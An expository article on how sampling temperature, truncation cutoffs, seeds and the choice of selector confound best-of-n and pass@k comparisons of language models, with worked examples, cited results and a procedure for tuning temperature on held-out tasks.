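# Sampling temperature and decoding settings as confounds in best-of-n results

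## What best-of-n measures and which settings shape the candidates

Best-of-n is a way to get a better answer from a language model by generating n answers to the same prompt and selecting one. It needs more computation when the model runs, but no further training. Researchers use it to raise scores on mathematics and programming tasks and to estimate what a model could do with many tries. Both uses depend on the n answers differing. How much they differ depends on the decoding settings, which control how the model's probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) are turned into text. The best known setting is temperature, a number that controls how random each choice of token is.

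Temperature can have a large effect on how much repeated tries help. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 publicly available models on competition programming tasks in twelve languages, using hidden tests to check each program. For one of them, the mid-sized coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, a single Python answer at temperature 0.2 was right 22.0 percent of the time, and at least one of five answers was right on 22.9 percent of the tasks. At temperature 1.0, the single-answer rate was almost the same, at 22.1 percent, but the five-answer rate was 29.7 percent. Across all twelve languages, going from one try to ten raised the model's success rate from 20.9 to 27.4 percent at the low temperature and from 20.6 to 33.2 percent at the high one. Someone who had run only the low-temperature Python experiment would have concluded that repeated tries are nearly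 useless for this model.

In the same tests, gpt-oss-120B, a larger model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, behaved differently. It gained about as much at temperature 0.2 (from 67.8 to 86.2 percent) as at temperature 1.0 (from 67.6 to 86.3 percent). A plausible reason is that answers can diverge over a long stretch of reasoning even when each choice is nearly certain, though the paper does not test this.

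### Selectors, pass@k and selection gain

Each of the n answers is a candidate, and the selector is whatever picks among them. Three kinds of selector are common. A perfect checker accepts every correct answer and no wrong ones. Hidden unit tests for a program, or an answer key for a sum, come close to this. A reward model is trained to score answers, but its scores are an imperfect measure of their quality. A majority vote picks the most frequent answer, so it works only when two answers can count as the same, which is possible for numbers but usually not for essays. Usage of the term "best-of-n" varies a little. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (Du, Yang and Welleck, 2025) reserves it for selection by a reward function and treats voting as a separate method, although both start from the same pool of candidates.

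The choice of selector greatly affects best-of-n results. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) drew 100 candidates per problem from a version of OpenAI's Codex model. They solved 77.5 percent of the problems when they used unit tests to select a candidate, but 44.5 percent when they selected the one with the highest average log-probability per token under the model itself.

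With a perfect checker, the usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k candidates is correct, averaged over tasks. If each draw on a task succeeds with probability p, all k draws fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k for that task is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This formula assumes that, for a given task and temperature, the draws are independent and come from one distribution, and that the checker makes no mistakes (Jeong, 2026, *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*).

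The opening case is possible because the averaging over tasks comes last. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance on every task in one test set, while in another it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. With one answer per task, it scores 50 percent on both. With five, it scores about 97 percent on the first set and still 50 percent on the second. Qwen2.5-Coder's results at temperature 0.2 look much like those on the second set. Even with ten tries at each Python task it reached only 23.7 percent, so it was solving nearly the same fifth of the tasks every time. A higher temperature seems to have spread its successes over more tasks without adding to their total. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, 2025) describes a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B, whose average accuracy hardly changed with temperature while its pass@k at large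 k did.

Nobody knows p in practice, so experimenters have to estimate pass@k from draws. Chen and colleagues draw a pool of n candidates for each task, count the c that are correct, and compute

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k candidates that contain no correct one. Note that the letter n has changed its job. In "best-of-n" it is the number of candidates that the selector sees, while in this formula that number is k and n is the size of the pool, which can be much larger. Chen and colleagues used a pool of 200 for values of k up to 100.

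Suppose a model answers a task five times and two of the answers are correct, and we want pass@2. There are C(5, 2) = 10 pairs, of which C(3, 2) = 3 hold only wrong answers, so the estimate is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. A tempting shortcut is to estimate p as 2/5 and put it into the earlier formula, which gives 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut is biased. Two draws on a task with p = 0.5 are enough to see in which direction. The true pass@2 is 0.75. Two draws yield no correct answer a quarter of the time, one correct answer half the time and two a quarter of the time. The shortcut returns 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases and so averages 0.625, while the formula returns 0, 1 and 1 and averages exactly 0.75. The gap shrinks as the pool grows, but two papers that estimate pass@k differently from small pools can disagree for no other reason. (For large pools the binomials overflow,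 and it is safer to multiply out the equivalent product of (1 − k/i) for i from n−c+1 to n, then subtract it from 1.)

*Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies models that do not write strictly from left to right, notes that the pass@k estimator is unbiased for independent samples. A method that steers later candidates away from earlier ones would break that independence. The paper also leaves a four-option multiple-choice test out of its pass@k results because blind guessing scores 1 − 0.75^k, which is already 94.37 percent at k = 10. On such a test, a model could get a high pass@k score even at a temperature that reduced it to guessing.

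Selection gain is the score of the selected candidate minus the average score of a single candidate under the same settings. With a perfect checker, it is pass@n minus pass@1, so in the opening case the gain from five Python tries was 0.9 points at temperature 0.2 and 7.6 points at 1.0. The gain is negative when the selector does worse than picking at random. Chen and colleagues found that selecting by total log-probability, rather than the average per token, could do slightly worse than random.

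A large gain from selection can come from worse single answers. For example, selection might raise the score from 40 to 60 percent at one temperature and from 25 to 58 percent at another. The second temperature has the larger gain (33 points against 20) but the lower final score, so both scores need reporting. The single-answer score also needs to come from the same settings as the n candidates. If an experimenter draws the candidates at temperature 1.0 and subtracts a single-answer score from temperature 0, the difference mixes the effect of selection with the effect of changing the temperature.

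### How a model's scores become a token

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score (the technical name is a logit). The software divides the scores by the temperature T and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function,

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the score of token i. It may then remove improbable tokens. Finally it draws one token at random from those that remain, appends it to the text, and the model scores the vocabulary again.

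If a vocabulary has three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the gap between their scores divided by the temperature. A one-point gap therefore makes the higher-scoring token about 2.7 times as likely as the other at temperature 1, 7.4 times at temperature 0.5 and 1.6 times at temperature 2. Lowering the temperature sharpens the distribution and raising it flattens it, but the tokens keep the same order of probability at any positive temperature.

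| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the token with score 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Probability of the token with score 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Probability of the token with score 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Tokens kept by top-k with k = 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tokens kept by a nucleus cutoff of 0.9 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Tokens kept by min-p at 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

(Because of rounding, some columns of probabilities add up to 1.01.)

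The last three rows show the common rules for removing improbable tokens. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, also known as top-p, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most probable token's. After any of these cutoffs, the software rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced the nucleus rule because a fixed k excludes reasonable words when many continuations would do and allows inappropriate ones when only one or two would.

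Temperature and cutoff interact. At temperature 1 the two leading tokens hold about 0.91 of the probability, so a nucleus cutoff of 0.9 keeps those two and excludes the third. At temperature 2 the same two tokens hold only 0.81, so the third is included and appears in 19 percent of draws. Raising the temperature therefore takes the third token from 0 to 19 percent with the cutoff, compared with 9 to 19 percent without it. An experiment that varies temperature with a nucleus cutoff switched on is varying both the relative probabilities of the tokens and which tokens can be drawn. The order of operations also matters. Du and colleagues write the rule with temperature first and the cutoff second, as in the table. A program that applied the cutoff first, to the original probabilities, would exclude the third token at every temperature.

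Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and users normally request it by setting the temperature to 0. Software treats this setting as a special case because the temperature formula would divide by zero. With greedy decoding, all n candidates should be identical, so a selector can't gain anything by choosing among them. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) note in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* that, without outside sources of randomness, a model's chance of solving a given question at temperature 0 is either 0 or 1.

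The seed is the number that starts the random number generator used to draw tokens. In the simplest version, the generator produces a number between 0 and 1 for each draw, and the software lays the token probabilities end to end and picks the token whose segment contains that number. In the three-token example, 0.70 lands on the second token at temperature 1 and on the first at temperature 0.5, so the same seed can produce different texts at different temperatures. An experimenter who sends n separate requests with the same seed may get n copies of one candidate.

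These small differences at each token build up over the length of an answer. Suppose an answer is 200 tokens long and every step has two possible tokens whose scores are 4.6 points apart. At temperature 1, the model picks the top token 99 percent of the time, and about 13.5 percent of answers match the greedy one in full. At temperature 0.5, it picks the top token 99.99 percent of the time, and about 98 percent of answers match. Five candidates would then all be identical about nine times in ten. In real text, most steps are closer to certain than this and a few are much more open, so the numbers are only an illustration, but low temperature reduces a selector's choices in the same way.

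Best-of-n needs candidates that differ in ways the selector can use, not just in wording. A checker can't separate five programs that have different variable names but the same bug, and a reward model can't separate five different essays that it scores alike.

### Whose score is it?

A confound is a factor that varies together with the one under study, so that their effects cannot be told apart. If model A runs at one temperature and model B at another, temperature is a confound in any comparison between them. The tables of Ivanova and colleagues contain a case that actually reverses a ranking. Devstral-Small-2505, another coding model, beats Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on Python with five tries at every temperature tested:

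| Temperature | Devstral-Small-2505, pass@5 | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 27.3 | 22.9 |
| 0.6 | 30.8 | 29.0 |
| 1.0 | 33.4 | 29.7 |

Suppose one paper had tested Devstral at temperature 0.2 and another had tested Qwen at 1.0. A reader comparing their best-of-n scores, 27.3 and 29.7 percent, would wrongly conclude that Qwen is the better model. The reader could not tell from the single-answer scores, 23.2 percent for Devstral and 22.1 percent for Qwen, that the settings had caused the gap.

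The selector can also be a confound. Wu and colleagues checked answers against the known solutions instead of using a reward model, to separate the effect of drawing more candidates from the quality of the reward model. A best-of-n score therefore depends on the model, its decoding settings, the number of candidates and the selector. The 29.7 percent above was measured for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct at temperature 1.0 with five draws and hidden tests, and it is weak evidence of how the same model would score at 0.2.

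Running every model at one shared temperature removes the difference in settings, but models do not respond equally to the same setting. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) compared thirteen open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, without any cutoff. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points of accuracy and the other seven lost at most 10. A shared temperature of 1.3 would therefore have handicapped some models far more than others, although these are single-answer scores and do not directly measure what selection would have recovered. Du and colleagues call using one temperature for all models and methods "clearly suboptimal".

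## Setting the temperature when a checker can recognise every correct answer

If no single temperature suits every model, an experimenter has to choose one for each, and the choice usually depends on the number of draws too. With a perfect checker, the best temperature is often higher for a hundred draws than for one. But on any single task, the best temperature for one draw is also the best for a hundred, so the usual explanation, that variety helps more when there are more draws, is incomplete.

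### Each task has one best temperature

If draws are independent and all use the same temperature, pass@k on a single task is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that one draw is correct. Pass@k rises with p, so the temperature with the highest p also has the highest pass@k, whatever k is. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) made this observation in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. Suppose p is 0.30 at temperature 0.2 and 0.20 at temperature 1.0. With ten draws, the model solves the task 97.2 percent of the time at the lower temperature and 89.3 percent at the higher one. Increasing the number of draws beyond ten narrows the gap, but the lower temperature stays ahead.

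When the checker is perfect, variety among the sampled answers has no value of its own. A higher temperature helps on a given task only if it makes correct answers more likely. Slocum and colleagues drew 128 solutions per mathematics problem from a version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, and found that 30 to 40 percent of them repeated a solution already drawn. They call this repetition a major cause of inefficiency, but replacing a repeated wrong solution with a new wrong one gains nothing.

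The best temperature for a whole test set can still change with k, because temperature affects tasks differently. Extra randomness mostly adds mistakes on tasks where the model's most probable answer is right, but it can make a correct answer more likely on tasks where the most probable answer is wrong. The number of draws, k, changes how much each kind of task counts towards the average.

### A test set whose best temperature rises with k

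Jeong works through a simple case. Half the tasks are easy, with p = 0.60 − 0.30t at temperature t, and half are hard, with p = 0.25 + 0.15t, for temperatures between 0 and 1. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 therefore halves the success rate on the easy tasks and takes the hard ones from 0.25 to 0.40. (These lines are only an illustration. At a real temperature of 0, each p would be 0 or 1.)

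The formulas give these success rates, in percent:

| Temperature | 1 draw | 3 draws | 10 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 75.7 | 97.2 |
| 0.32 | 40.1 | 76.6 | 98.5 |
| 0.67 | 37.5 | 75.4 | 99.0 |
| 1 | 35.0 | 72.1 | 98.3 |

The best temperature for the whole set is 0 for one or two draws, about 0.32 for three, 0.54 for five and 0.67 for ten. At each of these draw counts, the best temperature for an individual task is 0 if the task is easy and 1 if it is hard.

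The compromise shifts because, with more draws, a small change in p affects pass@k much more on hard tasks than on easy ones. The slope of pass@k with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1), which is 1 for every task when there is one draw. With ten draws at temperature 0, it is about 0.75 for a hard task and 0.003 for an easy one, since ten tries at p = 0.60 almost never all fail. Adding one percentage point to p on a hard task then raises its pass@10 by about 0.75 points, while losing a point on an easy task lowers it by only about 0.003 points.

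The same slopes explain why the optimum is still 0 at two draws. As the temperature rises, the success rate on easy tasks falls twice as fast as the rate on hard tasks rises. Raising the temperature above 0 therefore helps only when a hard task's slope is more than twice an easy task's. For k draws, the ratio of the slopes is (0.75/0.40)^(k−1), which is 1.9 for two draws and 3.5 for three.

As k grows further, the score depends increasingly on whichever group fails more often, so the best temperature approaches 7/9 (about 0.78), where both groups have the same p.

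### Jeong's condition, and a case where the optimum falls

Jeong also gives a general condition under which the best temperature can't fall as k grows. Write p_t(X) for the model's chance of solving task X with one draw at temperature t, and ṗ_t(X) for the rate at which that chance changes as t rises. The condition is that

m_t(u) = E[ṗ_t(X) | p_t(X) = u] / u

never increases as u increases. In words, take all the tasks that the model currently solves with probability u, find how much their success changes on average when the temperature rises slightly, and express that change as a proportion of u. The result must be at least as favourable for tasks with low success as for tasks with high success. Hard tasks need not improve. It is enough that they lose proportionally less than easy ones.

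The proof is short. The slope of the test set's pass@k with respect to temperature is

k · E[(1 − p)^(k−1) · ṗ] = k · E[p(1 − p)^(k−1) · (ṗ/p)]

On the right, each task's proportional change ṗ/p has the weight p(1 − p)^(k−1). Going from k draws to a larger number ℓ multiplies each weight by (1 − p)^(ℓ−k), which is larger for tasks with lower p. If those tasks also have higher ṗ/p, this shift in weight cannot lower the weighted average. So wherever a slight rise in temperature does not lower pass@k, it does not lower pass@ℓ either. If each curve also has a single peak, pass@ℓ peaks at a temperature at least as high as pass@k does.

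In the example, the proportional changes at temperature 0 are −0.5 for the easy tasks and +0.6 for the hard ones, so the condition holds there. It continues to hold until the two groups meet at 7/9.

In Jeong's second example, only a fifth of the tasks are easy, with p = 0.70 − 0.60t, and four fifths are hard, with p = 0.20 + 0.60t. The best temperature is 1 for one draw, 0.97 for two and 0.72 for three, and it approaches 0.42 as k grows. With a single draw, it is best to favour the large hard group as much as possible. But at temperature 1 that group succeeds 80 percent of the time and the formerly easy tasks only 10 percent, so the formerly easy tasks matter more as draws are added, and they need a lower temperature. The condition breaks down because the easy tasks become the harder ones above a temperature of 0.42. An experimenter who assumed that more draws always call for a higher temperature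 would adjust in the wrong direction.

Slocum and colleagues had already given this account informally, arguing that with many draws, hard tasks gain more from a small rise in p than easy tasks lose from an equal fall. They also suggested that higher temperatures help by making p vary more between tasks. Jeong objects that, with the same average, more variation between tasks lowers pass@k. In the earlier example, two test sets both scored 50 percent with one answer, but with five answers the more varied set still scored 50 percent while the other scored 97. The improvement must therefore come from raising p on the tasks that still fail.

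Jeong did not run any models, so experiments are needed to determine whether real models meet the condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the optimum may rise even on a test set that does not meet it.

### Best temperatures in practice

Chen and colleagues reported in 2021 that the best temperature rises with the number of samples. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature on their 164 Python problems was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. They used a nucleus cutoff of 0.95 throughout, so these temperatures may not be the best at other cutoffs.

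They also trained a variant, Codex-S, on correctly written standalone functions. Its best temperature was slightly higher than Codex's for every k above 1, and they used 0 for its pass@1 and 1 for its pass@100. They suggest that the extra training narrowed the range of programs the model tends to write, so restoring variety takes a higher temperature. With the temperature chosen separately for each model, Codex-S beat Codex by an average of 6.5 points on pass@1 and 15.1 points on pass@100. A temperature tuned on one version of a model may therefore be wrong for the next, even when the two differ only in their final training.

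On a harder set of programming problems, Chen and colleagues used temperature 0.6 for every k from 1 to 1,000, and noted that a lower temperature could have improved the single-answer scores. Using one temperature throughout saves computation, but it makes the gain over a single answer look larger than it would if the single answer were sampled at its best temperature.

Slocum and colleagues divided problems from two mathematics sets into easy, medium and hard, and drew up to 128 solutions for each. Temperature 1 did best on easy and medium problems. On hard problems, a higher temperature did worse with one draw but overtook temperature 1 as the number of draws increased. The room for improvement was small, though, and a temperature of 1.2 did badly in nearly every comparison. These results agree with Jeong's account, in which a higher temperature helps only on tasks the model is still failing.

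*The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Renze and Guven, 2024) reports a well-known negative result that seems to conflict with all this. Renze and Guven gave multiple-choice exams to nine models, asking each question ten times at each temperature. In their largest test, GPT-3.5 answered 1,000 questions at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, and its average accuracy did not differ significantly between temperatures (p = 0.403). They recommended temperature 0 for problem solving because it makes results easier to reproduce without reducing accuracy.

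That advice may suit someone who wants one answer, but it doesn't suit best-of-n, where extra draws at temperature 0 add nothing. A higher temperature can also spread successes over more tasks while the average stays steady. This seems to have happened with Qwen2.5-Coder, whose five-answer success rate on Python rose by almost 7 points between temperatures 0.2 and 1.0 while its single-answer rate barely changed.

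Renze and Guven's data contain a hint of this pattern. On two of their ten subject exams, a law-school reasoning test and SAT mathematics, accuracy on individual problems varied significantly with temperature while the average stayed similar. They traced this variation to temperature 0, where the model gets each problem either always right or always wrong. Wu and colleagues criticise the study because average accuracy hides the tasks that a model solves only rarely.

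The statistical test was also not very sensitive, because it treats the results at each temperature as independent groups even though the questions were the same. Most questions had accuracies near 0 or 1, so the large differences between questions could have hidden a modest effect of temperature, even on the accuracy of single answers.

### The tasks that decide the comparison

Orly and colleagues have the most detailed measurements of how temperature affects results on individual tasks. They tested four models, from Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-OSS 20B, on competition programming, mathematics, and multiple-choice questions about what story characters believe about one another's beliefs. For each task they tried between 16 and 38 temperatures and typically drew 1,500 answers at each, or about 10,000 for the harder programming tasks.

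Nearly all the tasks followed one of two patterns. If the model's greedy answer was right, success started at 1 and declined as the temperature rose. If the greedy answer was wrong, success started at 0, rose to a single peak and then declined. Orly and colleagues forced their fitted curves to have one peak, so the curves aren't evidence of a single peak. But they report that few tasks departed from the pattern in the raw data, and that most of those departures could have been noise.

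The peak temperature usually rose with difficulty. On the mathematics set, excluding tasks that peaked very close to 0, the average peak rose from 0.74 on the easiest tasks to 0.90 on the hardest for GPT-OSS 20B, and from 0.49 to 0.70 for Mistral 7B. But it fell from 1.14 to 0.99 for Qwen3-8B. Jeong's reverse case may therefore have counterparts in real models, although a falling average peak does not by itself show that the best temperature for the whole set falls with k.

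At any given budget, only some of the tasks have much influence on which temperature comes out best. Orly and colleagues define a task's hardness as −1/ln(1 − p), with p taken at the task's best temperature. This is the number of draws that gives about a 63 percent chance of solving it, and for small p it is close to 1/p. They show that the choice of sampling strategy makes the most difference on tasks whose hardness is about k. With ten draws, for example, suppose that a change of temperature raises p by a tenth of its value:

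| p before | p after | pass@10 before | pass@10 after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 99.90 | 99.97 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 65.1 | 68.8 | 3.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.0011 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.10 |

The model solves the easiest of these tasks almost every time with or without the change, and it almost never solves the hardest. Only the middle task, which takes about ten attempts, gains much. In general, the effect of a small proportional change in p is proportional to p(1 − p)^(k−1). This is the same weight as in Jeong's proof, and it is largest at p = 1/k.

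The range of influential task difficulties is fairly wide. Orly and colleagues calculate that the value of an extra draw stays above 37 percent of its maximum over a roughly twentyfold range of difficulty. For k = 100, this covers tasks that need between about 32 and 625 draws. Jeong cautions that if a test set has few tasks near p = 1/k, or if temperature barely affects those tasks, the difference between temperatures may come from other tasks.

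### One temperature or several

An experimenter can also spread the k draws over several temperatures. Wu and colleagues argue for this, using results from four Qwen3 models on five benchmarks. They drew 1,024 answers per task at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one greedy answer. Some tasks had correct answers at one temperature and none at another. When a task counted as solved if any of its answers was right, the share of tasks solved was on average 7.3 percentage points higher than with 1,024 draws at temperature 0.6.

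The mixture in that comparison used about twelve times as many draws as the single temperature. Wu and colleagues tested similar budgets only with Qwen3-4B on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, an American high-school mathematics competition. Going from 1,024 to 13,312 draws at a single temperature solved no further problems, after they used GPT-5 to exclude correct answers reached by invalid reasoning. Mixing temperatures solved two more, a gain of 6.7 percentage points, compared with 13.3 for the same model and test in the main comparison. The 13,312-draw run used temperature 0.7 and the main baseline used 0.6, so a better single temperature may account for some of the difference.

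Rare successes are also hard to attribute to a particular temperature. In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, Qwen3-4B solved a problem in 2 of 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7 and in none at 0.9. If the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, all 1,024 attempts would still fail about 13 percent of the time. Across twelve temperatures, a few such gaps would appear by chance.

The largest gain, 18 points for Qwen3-1.7B, came on the test about characters' beliefs. Each question lists 15 possible answers, so a model picking among them uniformly at random would almost certainly choose the right one at least once in 1,024 draws. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that weaker models sometimes solve these questions for spurious reasons. Without that test, the average gain is 6.6 points.

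Orly and colleagues found that, at equal budgets, the best possible mixture of temperatures beat every fixed temperature by about 10 percent for at least some values of k. Most of that advantage disappeared when they let the single temperature change with k. Jeong's first example shows the same pattern. Ten draws score 97.2 percent at temperature 0 and 98.3 percent at temperature 1. The best mixture, three draws at 0 and seven at 1, scores 99.1 percent, but a single temperature of 0.67 scores 99.0 percent.

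Part of the reason is that mixing temperatures wastes draws. Suppose two tasks have different best temperatures, and each task's best temperature is useless for the other. Splitting k draws evenly between the two temperatures gives each task only k/2 useful draws. A single compromise temperature gives each task all k draws, but with a lower success rate per draw, p. When success rates are small, splitting does better only if p at the best temperature is more than twice p at the compromise. For instance, if p is 0.20 at the best temperatures and 0.12 at the compromise, ten draws solve each task 67 percent of the time with the split and 72 percent with the compromise. If p at the compromise is only 0.08, the compromise solves each task 57 percent of the time, and the split does better. Splitting wastes less when each best temperature also works a little for the other task. Orly and colleagues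 find that if success rate follows a bell-shaped curve over temperature, splitting does better once the peak rate is about 1.65 times the compromise rate.

Orly and colleagues found that the range of temperatures with at least half the peak success rate narrows only slowly as tasks get harder, so tasks of similar hardness often share a workable temperature. Tasks of very different hardness may not, but at any given k one of them has little influence on the score. A single temperature tuned to k therefore suits most of the tasks that matter to the score at that k.

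The two papers conflict less than they appear to. Wu and colleagues compared mixing with a fixed temperature not tuned to the budget, and they used very large budgets, where the undecided tasks are the hardest and share the fewest temperatures. Orly and colleagues left out tasks that succeed less than once in a thousand draws even at their best temperature. This makes little difference at budgets up to about 160. But at their largest budget, 1,024, tasks that need up to 6,400 draws still have some influence by their own calculation, so they may have understated the benefit of mixing there.

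They also studied fairly small models and kept the answers short. For the mathematics and belief questions, for example, they turned off the Qwen models' long reasoning mode. The results may not transfer to models that reason at length. Temperature may matter less for some of those models, since gpt-oss-120B's gains were almost identical at 0.2 and 1.0.

Jeong gives an exact test for whether mixing two temperatures A and B can beat using either one for all k draws. Both of these must be true:

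E[(1 − p_A)^(k−1) · (p_B − p_A)] > 0

E[(1 − p_B)^(k−1) · (p_A − p_B)] > 0

The first line means that if all k − 1 draws so far have used A and failed, the next draw is more likely to succeed with B than with A. The second line is the same statement with A and B exchanged.

When the temperature can't be tuned, spreading the samples evenly over a plausible range of temperatures is a reasonable fallback. In Orly and colleagues' comparison, this did somewhat worse than a well-tuned single temperature, but never much worse.

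### Choosing a temperature on held-out tasks

The following procedure assumes a perfect checker and a budget of k draws per task. Replacing the checker with a reward model or a majority vote can change the best temperature, so tuning has to use the same selector as the final experiment.

1. Fix k, the model, the prompt, the probability cutoffs and the limit on answer length, and vary only the temperature.

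2. Set aside tuning tasks that will not appear in the final result. Chen and colleagues took the best of two or three temperatures for some rival models on the same 164 problems they reported, which tends to flatter a score because the winner is partly the luckiest. The difficulty of the tuning tasks need not match the final test closely. When Orly and colleagues distorted the mix of difficulties at random and chose temperatures on the distorted set, about 90 percent of even the severe distortions cost less than a tenth of the score. But the set does need tasks that the model solves roughly once in k draws. If it solves every task easily or never, all temperatures will look alike.

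3. Try a grid of temperatures such as 0.2 to 1.2 in steps of 0.2, and extend it if the best value is at either end. The useful range depends on the model. GPT-3.5's accuracy began to fall above 1.0 in Renze and Guven's tests and reached zero around 1.6, while many of Qwen3-8B's mathematics tasks peaked above 1.0.

4. Draw more than k answers per task at each temperature, count the correct ones, and apply the pass@k formula of Chen and colleagues. For k = 10, a pool of 50 answers on 200 tasks at six temperatures comes to 60,000 answers. The same counts also give pass@k for every smaller k.

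5. Choose the temperature with the highest pass@k at the planned k, even if another has a better pass@1. If several are within the noise of one another, the data can't separate them and any of them will do.

6. If the final budget is too large to tune at directly, test Jeong's condition before extrapolating. Group the tasks by success rate at one temperature and compare each group's proportional change at the next temperature up. Use separate draws for the grouping and for the comparison. Otherwise a task that failed ten times by bad luck will join the hard group and then seem to improve. If harder groups have the more favourable changes across the grid and the pass@k curves have single peaks, the best temperature at the small budget is a lower bound for the large one.

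7. Use the same counts to estimate p for each task and apply the two-line test for mixing. With few draws per task, confirm any apparent advantage on fresh draws, because errors in the estimates can make two temperatures look more complementary than they are.

8. Run the chosen setting on the final tasks. Report pass@k and pass@1 at that temperature, and also pass@1 at the temperature that was best for single answers. The last figure tells readers how much the extra draws gained over the best single answer.

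## Setting the temperature when a reward model or a vote does the selecting

Unlike a perfect checker, a reward model sometimes picks a wrong answer over a correct one, and it has more chances to do so with more candidates and more varied ones. A higher temperature can then raise the reward scores of the selected answers while lowering their quality. A majority vote instead fails when the correct answer is not the most common one.

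### When a better score comes with a worse answer

Suppose that a reward model's scores for one prompt follow a normal distribution. The expected score of the best of n independent candidates is then

mean + spread × e(n)

where the spread is the standard deviation of the scores and e(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Its value is 0 for one draw, 1.03 for 4, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. A wider distribution therefore gains more from selection.

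If scores have mean 0 and spread 0.5 at a low temperature, and mean −0.5 and spread 1 at a high one, the average answer is worse at the high temperature, but with about four or more candidates the best-scoring answer looks better there.

To work out the true quality of the selected answer, we need to know how closely score and quality agree. Assume that quality has the same mean and spread as the score at each temperature, that the two are jointly normal, and that their correlation is 0.8 at the low temperature and 0.4 at the high one. A candidate that scores x above the mean is then on average only 0.8x or 0.4x above it in quality, and the expected quality of the selected answer is

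mean + correlation × spread × e(n)

| | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the selected answer, low temperature | 0 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 1.25 |
| Score of the selected answer, high temperature | −0.50 | 0.53 | 1.27 | 2.01 |
| True quality, low temperature | 0 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| True quality, high temperature | −0.50 | −0.09 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

With 16 candidates, the high temperature gets a higher reward-model score than the low temperature (1.27 versus 0.88) but produces lower quality (0.21 versus 0.71). An experimenter who tuned the temperature on the reward model's scores would therefore choose the worse temperature.

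These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the two correlations. For a given number of candidates, the gain from selection depends on the product of correlation and spread, which is 0.4 at both temperatures here. Selection therefore improves quality equally at both, and the high temperature never makes up its initial half-point deficit. If its correlation were 0.6, the high temperature would catch up at about 100 candidates, and at 0.8 it would be ahead with six or more.

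The correlation doesn't have to fall as temperature rises. If the reward model's errors had the same typical size at both temperatures, the wider spread in quality would make it easier to tell good answers from bad. In the example, the correlation at the high temperature would then be about 0.94, and that temperature would give the better result at n = 16, about 1.2 versus 0.71. The result therefore depends on whether the reward model makes larger errors at a higher temperature, for example because the text is unlike anything in its training data.

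In the normal model, more candidates never reduce quality as long as the correlation is positive. Real reward models can do worse than that, because a few bad answers may get very high scores. Suppose that 30 percent of candidates are correct at either temperature, but that a small share are misleading: they are wrong, and the reward model prefers them to every correct answer. It ranks all other wrong answers below the correct ones. If the share of correct candidates is p and the share of misleading ones is f, the selected answer is correct with probability

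(1 − f)^n − (1 − p − f)^n

which is the chance of drawing no misleading candidate minus the chance of drawing neither a misleading nor a correct one. If f is 1 percent at the low temperature and 5 percent at the high one, the success rates in percent are:

| | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker, either temperature | 30 | 76 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Reward model, low temperature | 30 | 73 | 85 | 37 |
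| Reward model, high temperature | 30 | 64 | 44 | 0.6 |

When the reward model selects the answer, success rises with n and then falls, peaking at n = 6 at the high temperature and n = 10 at the low one. The single-answer score and pass@k are identical at the two temperatures, so neither can be used to predict this difference.

### Gemma on competition mathematics

In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (December 2024), Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues found much the same pattern in real models. They tested Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards, on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. To select among the smaller model's answers, they used another 2-billion-parameter Gemma that they had trained to predict whether an answer was correct.

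With a perfect checker, both accuracy and the best temperature rose with the number of candidates, n. Lower temperatures were generally better with the trained selector, and accuracy tended to fall as n grew. It fell faster at higher temperatures and rose only at very low ones. Chow and colleagues attribute this to high temperatures producing more bad answers, some of which the selector wrongly ranks first.

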